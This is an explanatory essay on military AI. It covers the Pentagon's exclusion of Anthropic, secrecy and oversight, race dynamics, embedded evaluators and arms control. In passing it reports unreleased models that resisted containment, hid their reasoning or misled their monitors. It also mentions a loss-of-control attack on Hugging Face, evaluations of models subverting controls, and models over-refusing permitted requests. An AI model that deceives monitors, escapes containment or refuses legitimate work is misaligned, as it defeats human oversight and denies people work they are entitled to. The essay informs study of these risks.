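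Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions, but it doubted Claude's reliability and argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. "Lawful" is also a weak limit when the executive branch interprets much of the law for itself and can change its own policies by order. The democratic argument therefore supports limits set by Congress more strongly than it supports a defense secretary's preferences. A Senate committee has approved draft rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, but the House version defers more to the Pentagon and passage is uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

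The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two different laws. Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them and denied it a fair process. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. But Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

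On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law, two to one. The majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation and cause it to fail (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). It held that this law, unlike the one Lin considered, does not require malice by the supplier. The dissenting judge thought it does, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

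Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael has maintained his hard line, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also prevented battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*), a much broader set of restrictions than the two refusals in Lin's account.

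Even if Anthropic won its case completely, the Pentagon could still use another developer's model for the two purposes Anthropic refused to allow. Seventeen former national-security officials warned the court that companies can't keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them excluded (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A supplier's refusal would limit an army only if every other capable supplier also refused. Open-weight models make that nearly impossible, because an army that has downloaded one doesn't need the developer's permission to use it.

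## What military secrecy hides and what it protects

An army that runs a model on its own classified network decides who learns how well the model works. Civilian products have many users, who find faults and are free to complain about them. Classification limits who can use the military version and can make it a crime to describe its faults publicly.

### Who may see the errors

The main American rules for classifying information come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Officials may mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether they expect its release to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. A person needs a clearance at that level, a signed promise not to disclose the information, and a job that requires it in order to read it. A new document that repeats classified facts must carry the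 same marking.

The military's findings about a model can be secret even if anyone can buy the model. Suppose analysts test a chatbot on 500 intercepted messages and find that it mistranslates 20. The messages are classified Secret, so a report that quotes the mistakes is Secret too. Analysts in another command may start using the same chatbot without seeing the report. The company that could fix the fault may not see the report either, unless some of its staff have clearances and work on that contract.

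Secrecy slows learning most when errors are rare. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, a unit that uses the program 1,000 times has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. In a million uses by the public, the fault would appear about 100 times, and some of those users would post about it. Armed forces can pool their records, but need-to-know rules discourage that.

Independent researchers can't rerun a secret test, and rival companies can't run their own products on it. Journalists depend on sources who risk prison. Judges usually defer when the government argues that evidence is too sensitive to disclose. In the leading American case, *United States v. Reynolds*, the widows of three civilian engineers sued after a B-29 bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal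 without reading the report. In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found a declassified copy. It described an engine fire and poor maintenance, and gave no details of the secret equipment.

The 2009 order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. The rule is hard to enforce because most people who might object can't see the information.

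### The double black box

AI makes this secrecy harder to oversee, as the law professor Ashley Deeks argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025). Classification already hides from outsiders how the state makes national-security decisions. When those decisions rely on AI, even officials who can see them may be unable to explain them, because the people who use a model often can't tell why it produced a particular answer.

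When a model is both opaque and secret, each problem weakens the usual remedy for the other. People can cope with an opaque model by testing it very widely, as the public does with ChatGPT, but secrecy limits who can test it. They can cope with a secret decision if an insider they trust understands the reasons for it, but even an insider may not understand how an opaque model reached its output.

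Some insiders have both security clearances and a duty to scrutinise military activity. Inspectors general investigate their own departments, members of congressional committees receive secret briefings, and military lawyers review operations in advance. These checks can work. For example, the Pentagon's inspector general published the account of how the programme to reduce civilian harm had broken down.

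*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, describes how AI weakens these checks. Lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Lawmakers may not know that an AI system contributed to a civilian's death or helped to write an intelligence report, so they won't know which incidents to investigate. Some lawmakers may not want to investigate, since both parties regard AI as essential to competition with China. The president can also remove investigators, as Trump did in January 2025 when he dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

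Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk national-security uses of AI, ban AI from nuclear command and control, and require reports to Congress like those for covert action. Patel doubts that the reporting rules for covert action would transfer easily to AI. A covert operation is a distinct event that somebody approves, whereas software that supports battlefield decisions may run all day. Congress would have to choose which of the software's outputs to hear about, and hire people who could understand them.

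The United States already has a precedent for publishing more. Congress required the government to review important opinions of its secret surveillance court for release, and the public has learned from the redacted versions how some surveillance programmes work. Patel suggests doing something similar with the inventories of high-impact AI systems that a 2024 presidential memorandum required security agencies to compile. The memorandum did not require them to publish anything from those inventories.

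Even full publication would not settle how many errors are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, contrast AI with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, a number that legislators and regulators can debate. They complain that AI developers now largely decide for themselves what is safe enough, including for military use.

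### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

A state can hide a fatal military accident for years, as the Soviet Union did. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of more than a million people, and killed at least 66. Ken Alibek, a former official of the Soviet weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had recorded this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter.

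The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons, so it could not admit what the laboratory was making. Officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB took hospital records. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation to scientists in the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons for decades, found it plausible. American intelligence agencies had suspected a weapons accident since 1980 but couldn't prove it.

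Two pathologists in the city, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. These showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria rather than swallowed them in bad meat. In May 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak. The team published its results in 1994, 15 years after the accident.

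This is an extreme case, because the Soviet Union had no free press and was hiding a treaty violation as well as an accident. After the Kabul drone strike in 2021, American journalists discredited the Pentagon's account in less than two weeks. But Meselson could reconstruct the leak because the wind had determined where people died. A targeting program's error may leave no such trace, because a missile does the same damage whether or not it hits the right house. To learn whether the software contributed, investigators need its logs, which the military holds, along with the unpublished report on Minab.

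### The case for withholding methods

The Soviet government could have admitted the anthrax leak without publishing instructions for drying the spores. Such instructions are worth keeping secret because they would give a group like Aum Shinrikyo some of the practical knowledge it lacked. Keeping methods secret can therefore make civilian spread less dangerous, even when keeping accidents secret makes military use more dangerous.

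AI companies now face similar choices. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to adopt those standards in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

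Anthropic had been more open in July, when the flaws it found did not affect any system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Openness also made some of this work easy to check. Researchers with a full attack like the one on HAWK can share the code so anyone can confirm that it recovers the keys, as Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains. The public can't check the December findings that way.

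Withholding the details also made it hard to tell how worried to be. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages from government and industry that left even security experts unsure how severe the threat was. Bitcoin plunged, and the joint statement was partly an attempt to calm people.

The methods may not stay secret for long, because Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately and warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Withholding the methods helps only if defenders use the delay to replace the old cryptography, and even then spies may later decrypt messages they have already recorded. The National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but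 rule out immediate threat* (2026), but they appear to have continued.

The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so an unpublished weakness is both a danger and an opportunity for it. On 2 December it publicly urged a faster move to the new standards, though it had handled an earlier flaw very differently.

### An exploit that escaped

EternalBlue was NSA software for breaking into computers through a flaw in Windows file sharing. Former employees told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the software. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had begun publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016.

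| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix for the flaw |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads around the world |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine |

WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. England's health service cancelled around 19,000 appointments, and the British government later estimated the cost to the service at £92 million. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, limited the damage by registering a web address that stopped the program from spreading.

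NotPetya arrived in an update to Ukrainian tax software, then moved between computers using stolen passwords, EternalBlue and a related NSA exploit. It looked like ransomware but made data unrecoverable. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost between $250 million and $300 million.

The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, so states seem to have carried out the two worst attacks. But criminals also used EternalBlue, some of them to mine cryptocurrency on hijacked computers before WannaCry appeared. Anyone could download a tool that one of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies had built. A state's secret capability can therefore become a civilian one without any company releasing a product.

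Adversaries may also acquire secret hacking tools by copying them from attacks they observe. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of NSA tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied them from an attack it had observed.

Windows users had 59 days to install the fix before WannaCry, and many didn't. They would have had years if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it. But the agency would have lost intelligence it considered valuable. Because that intelligence is secret, outsiders can't judge whether it was worth the later damage.

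If a government trained a model to find such flaws, it would have to protect the model's files, which would be far bigger than EternalBlue and harder to smuggle out. But a leak could do more lasting harm, because nobody could recall the stolen model, and it could keep finding new flaws after Microsoft fixed the earlier ones.

### Outside assessors in AI companies

AI companies also keep secrets, including unreleased models and unpublished incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. Companies have some of the same reasons for secrecy as armies, and they also want to keep valuable information from competitors.

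Since October 2026, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let evaluators see more and report their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have less access, and some need permission to publish.

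In an earlier project at Anthropic, METR examined internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

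METR could still disagree publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models.

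Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that assessors can't read the company's internal chat and that Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

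### Whether armed forces have an equivalent

The Pentagon has a partial equivalent in the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983. It oversees realistic tests of major weapons and sends Congress and the defense secretary a yearly report, much of which is public. Its staff can see classified results, but they work for the department they assess. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46.

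Deeks suggests a board of experts with security clearances, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. Patel supports the idea but thinks the existing board would need a much wider mission and more resources. Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum.

Congress has successfully used outsiders with security clearances before. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of American nuclear weapons. They read classified material and published an unclassified report that December. They warned that an accident while handling a Trident II missile could set off its rocket fuel and the explosives in the warheads beside it. They could explain this danger without revealing how to build a warhead.

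Nobody has announced a comparable review of the AI in Maven. The assessors inside the companies can't easily provide one, because Anthropic doesn't give METR access to customer data, and none of the four projects at OpenAI covers how the military uses OpenAI's models.

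## Speed and the incentives to deploy early

Outside reviewers need time, and a government may refuse to give it to them if it thinks a rival is about to field the same technology. Companies face similar pressure when a competitor is about to release a better model.

### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call the military version of this problem the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are only for defence, so it arms too. Both end up poorer and no safer, even if neither wanted a war. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Software makes that distinction hard, because a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage is as useful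 for invading a neighbour as for guarding a border.

Suppose that states A and B have each developed an AI targeting system and can either deploy it now or wait until they finish testing it. A state gains 4 points if it alone deploys and loses 4 if only its rival does. If both deploy, the advantages cancel out. A state that deploys early also loses 2 points from expected accidents. A's result comes first in each cell.

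| | B waits | B deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **A deploys early** | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B waits, A gets 2 by deploying and 0 by waiting. If B deploys, A gets −2 by deploying and −4 by waiting. Either way, A does better by deploying, and so does B. Both therefore deploy and get −2, although each would have got 0 if both had waited.

If accidents subtract 5 points instead of 2, each state does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, and neither needs a treaty to make it wait. But governments may not count all of the harm. If 3 of those 5 points represent deaths of foreign civilians, and governments ignore those deaths, both states will act as though accidents subtract 2 points and will deploy early again.

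Each state's beliefs about its rival can also matter. If deploying alone is worth 1 point instead of 4, and the other original numbers stay the same, each state prefers to wait if it expects its rival to wait, and to deploy otherwise. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned of this kind of danger in Foreign Affairs (2019). He argued that the real risk for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to rush out unsafe AI, rather than that the country would fall behind.

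Rivals have more reason to cooperate when they face the same choice every year. Suppose each state in the original table promises to wait, but will deploy early permanently if the other does not wait. A state that cheats gains 2 points this year and loses 2 in every later year. A government therefore gains nothing overall by cheating if it gives next year at least half as much weight as this year. If the victim takes two years to notice, next year must have at least about 0.71 times the weight of this year. Secret software is hard to detect, so such an agreement would be fragile.

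### A race with more than two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

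A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster, which costs *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

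**s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller**

Teams are less careful when they have more rivals, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own project dangerous. A larger *µ* makes teams more careful because skill then matters more than the small lead a team gets by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if teams know their own capability, or everyone's. In the last case the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.3 over a bitter rival (*e* = 1) would therefore run a 70 percent risk of disaster. With *µ* set to 2, their formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

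| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge raises the danger because a team that finds out it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. Adding teams usually raises it too, but if teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

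Military rivalry only partly matches the second row of the model's assumptions, because states are few but may hate each other. In the table, two bitter rivals with good spies have a 42 percent chance of disaster, while five companies that dislike each other half as much and publish their test scores have a 45 percent chance. Nobody has measured real enmity on this scale, so these figures can't establish whether military use or civilian spread is riskier. They do show that having few competitors gives little protection if they are hostile enough.

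The model probably understates the danger from many actors, because in it only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, the losers of a race also deploy their weapons, and developers of open-weight models release theirs a few months behind the leaders.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The clearest evidence of military haste is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In this memo, which he signed on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. He told the department to assume that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system does what people intend.

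The memo told officials to arrange for forces to get the newest AI models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Leaders of seven priority projects must report monthly on how fast they are deploying. One of the projects develops AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth also listed testing, certification and security approvals among the "blockers" to eliminate where they slow deployment. A Barrier Removal Board, which Emil Michael's office set up and which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. That appears to include the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which is policy, although Hegseth didn't mention it.

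Adoption has been quick since then. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, went from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. The Navy's AI strategy repeats Hegseth's judgement about speed and alignment. Much of this use is office work, where a mistake usually does little harm. The compressed planning before the strike on Minab came seven weeks after the memo, but the immediate pressure came from the demand for an overwhelming first day.

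Hegseth's position has some merit. If better software would have identified the school at Minab, waiting for that software also led to deaths. But whether delay is more dangerous than haste depends on the system, and an army needs to test each one to find out.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy who also led the study of Aum Shinrikyo, had given nearly the opposite advice in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepted that the United States had good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals, but argued that superiority does not guarantee security, because a stronger arsenal may deter an enemy from attacking but can't prevent accidents. New technology also spreads, often to countries that spend less on safety, so an American advance can eventually lead to an accident abroad that harms Americans.

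Danzig expected armed forces to lose control of some of what they built, and thought keeping a human in the loop would help less and less. He recommended designing systems to fail gracefully, planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and helping opponents control their own technology. The last proposal makes sense if a rival's escaped pathogen or runaway program could reach the United States, but it is hard to reconcile with a strategy of staying ahead.

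Khlaaf and Myers West worry that lower military standards will spread to civilian life, because military safety-engineering standards can set precedents for civilian systems whose failure could kill people. Civilian standards also influence military ones. They point out that Chauncey Starr worked out limits for nuclear risk during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so a race doesn't justify going without such limits. They also argue that weak standards could put the United States at a disadvantage, because an adversary can exploit unreliable and insecure software.

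They describe a plausible way for lower standards to spread but offer little evidence that this has happened with AI. The Pentagon's purchasing rules may have a more direct effect. In a memo, Hegseth ordered that contracts include "any lawful use" language, and the dispute with Anthropic showed what a supplier that wants stricter terms can lose.

### Reasons for armies to be slow

A commander may lose the battle if a weapon fails, and has to write to the families of any friendly troops it kills. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion, after tests showed that it couldn't cope with the threat it was meant to counter.

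In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said that senior American officers generally want people to stay in control because they have a healthy scepticism about AI. Navies have seldom used their ships' automatic missile defences in war. Armies tend to be cautious about adopting such technology, partly because nobody knows what will work until a war begins. Scharre also thinks that being first matters less than working out how to use a technology well, as with tanks and aircraft. If so, the advantage of winning a race is smaller than Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model.

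Scharre also objects to the phrase "arms race", which scholars use for rivals that push each other into unusually high military spending. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that spending on military AI was far too low to qualify. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre cited a Bloomberg estimate that this spending was about 1 percent of the US defence budget, and said the American military was at least five years behind the frontier in adopting AI. If so, a six-to-12-month lead by American AI companies over Chinese ones would make little difference on the battlefield.

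Low spending is weak evidence of caution, though, because skipping a test costs less than running it. And the five-year lag no longer applies to all military AI. Staff working in Maven now use recent commercial models, and Hegseth has asked for updates within a month. Slow purchasing still gives partial protection against haste in hardware. The Pentagon chose the F-35 fighter's design in 2001 but, after long delays in testing, did not approve full-rate production until March 2024. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered roughly 1,000 jets.

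Competition could also wear down the officers' reluctance. Scharre recalled Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, asking how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre expects that over several decades, swarms of drones will gradually come to react to one another too quickly for people to intervene. In the extreme case, opposing machines would escalate a crisis before anyone could stop them. Scharre finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but doesn't know how anyone would enforce it.

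In cyber operations, Scharre worries that attackers who tolerate risk will deploy unpredictable AI agents more readily than cautious defenders. A ransomware gang doesn't answer to a parliament if its program spreads to a hospital it didn't mean to attack, which is a good reason to think some civilians will be hastier than most armies. But Scharre was comparing attackers with defenders, and states attack too. The Russian campaign that rebuilt its malware automatically shows that a state intelligence service can be quick to use AI agents when it expects to deny responsibility.

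### Pressure to release

AI companies need revenue from users to train their next models, and those users can switch to a competitor within hours. An AI researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building despite their fears because of commercial pressure and worry about "less responsible" competitors. That worry is another case of the security dilemma, since each company can believe that it makes the world safer by staying ahead of the others.

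Customers can also press companies to relax safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in September after customers complained about their cost and how readily they refused requests. Closed models do sometimes refuse requests they should accept, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the break-in.

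Many of the people building the strongest models doubt that their employers can release them safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety.

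The sources were anonymous, and Mills gives no figure for how many employees share their view. Both companies have also held back at times. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). When OpenAI prepared to release Astra widely in September, it at first limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. The company was heading for a stock-market listing at the time, which gave it a strong reason to impress investors. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow later releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

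Some people at the companies favor keeping the most capable models for internal use. That would slow civilian spread, but Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Restricting models to internal use would also leave a few executives with abilities that nobody outside could match, which is one of the conditions that Davidson and colleagues fear could lead to a coup.

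A company that releases a model too early also rushes the armed forces, because the Pentagon's 30-day deadline starts when the model is released to the public.

### Whether states have agreed to slow down

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members held their five-yearly conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups asked them to spend one year negotiating a binding agreement.

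The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. According to A News, governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible.

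The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. It noted that in October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument, in a resolution of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, but the weapons convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most want. A News reported that the United States and Russia opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules, and that campaigners counted more than 95 states that supported a treaty at the conference.

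Supporters could negotiate a ban outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, although the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A similar ban on some autonomous weapons might make those weapons less acceptable, but it would do little to reduce rivalry between the states that stayed out. It also might not cover a program like Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve.

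The United States and China have made narrower statements. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this agreement. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details.

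None of these statements commits either country to delay deploying anything. People approved the strike on Minab, so a promise of human involvement would not have prevented it. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the US announced after a September 2026 summit may be more useful, because it is close to what Danzig recommended and doesn't require either side to give up a weapon.

### What the public accepts

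Voters might push governments to be more careful, but *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) suggests they would do so only for some uses. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study, 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

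That last use was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Identifying targets for air strikes was more acceptable. People who expected AI to benefit society supported its military use the most, and those with hawkish foreign policy views were also more supportive than average.

People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more in favour of military AI, which Jungherr and colleagues hadn't expected. One explanation they offer is the security dilemma: someone who thinks AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it before a rival does. Another is that some people consider AI important, for both good and ill. A single survey isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Ipsos asked its questions before the strike on Minab, which may have changed some people's minds about AI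 and air strikes.

### A few states or many companies

Restraint is easier to arrange among states because there are few of them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point to treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. Each side could check the other's compliance. For example, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same.

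Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. A targeting program can run on ordinary servers, and an inspector who examined it couldn't be sure that the army would run the same version the next day. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear weapons development, and that the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Even agreements that are easier to verify can lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

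Only a few companies build the most capable models, so they too could try to agree on limits. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers stop at a common threshold until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, the threshold would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower score means better prediction.

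Pachocki acknowledged that developers measure perplexity on different data, and that it doesn't measure the large gains models make by reasoning before they answer. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that limiting perplexity would help but that other ways of slowing down would work better. They note that a company could cheat by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it might stay within the limit.

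OpenAI also published its own perplexity results. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki conceding that this showed competitors where the company stood. In the race model, that kind of knowledge makes teams less careful. But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams could agree to be more careful than competition would otherwise allow, and teams couldn't check such an agreement without sharing some information.

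An agreement among companies is much easier to enforce than one among states. The US government can fine OpenAI or forbid it to train a model, but no authority can do the same to the US or Chinese government. This advantage shrinks when the companies are in different countries, because American firms will hesitate to stop if Chinese firms continue, so the two governments have to negotiate. It disappears for the millions of people who can download a model, since they can't bargain collectively and no inspector could visit them all.

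Restraint is probably easiest among the few companies at the frontier, harder among rival states, and close to impossible among everyone who already has a model's weights. But the US government would have to enforce any limit on American companies, and its own strategy requires access to their newest models within 30 days of release.
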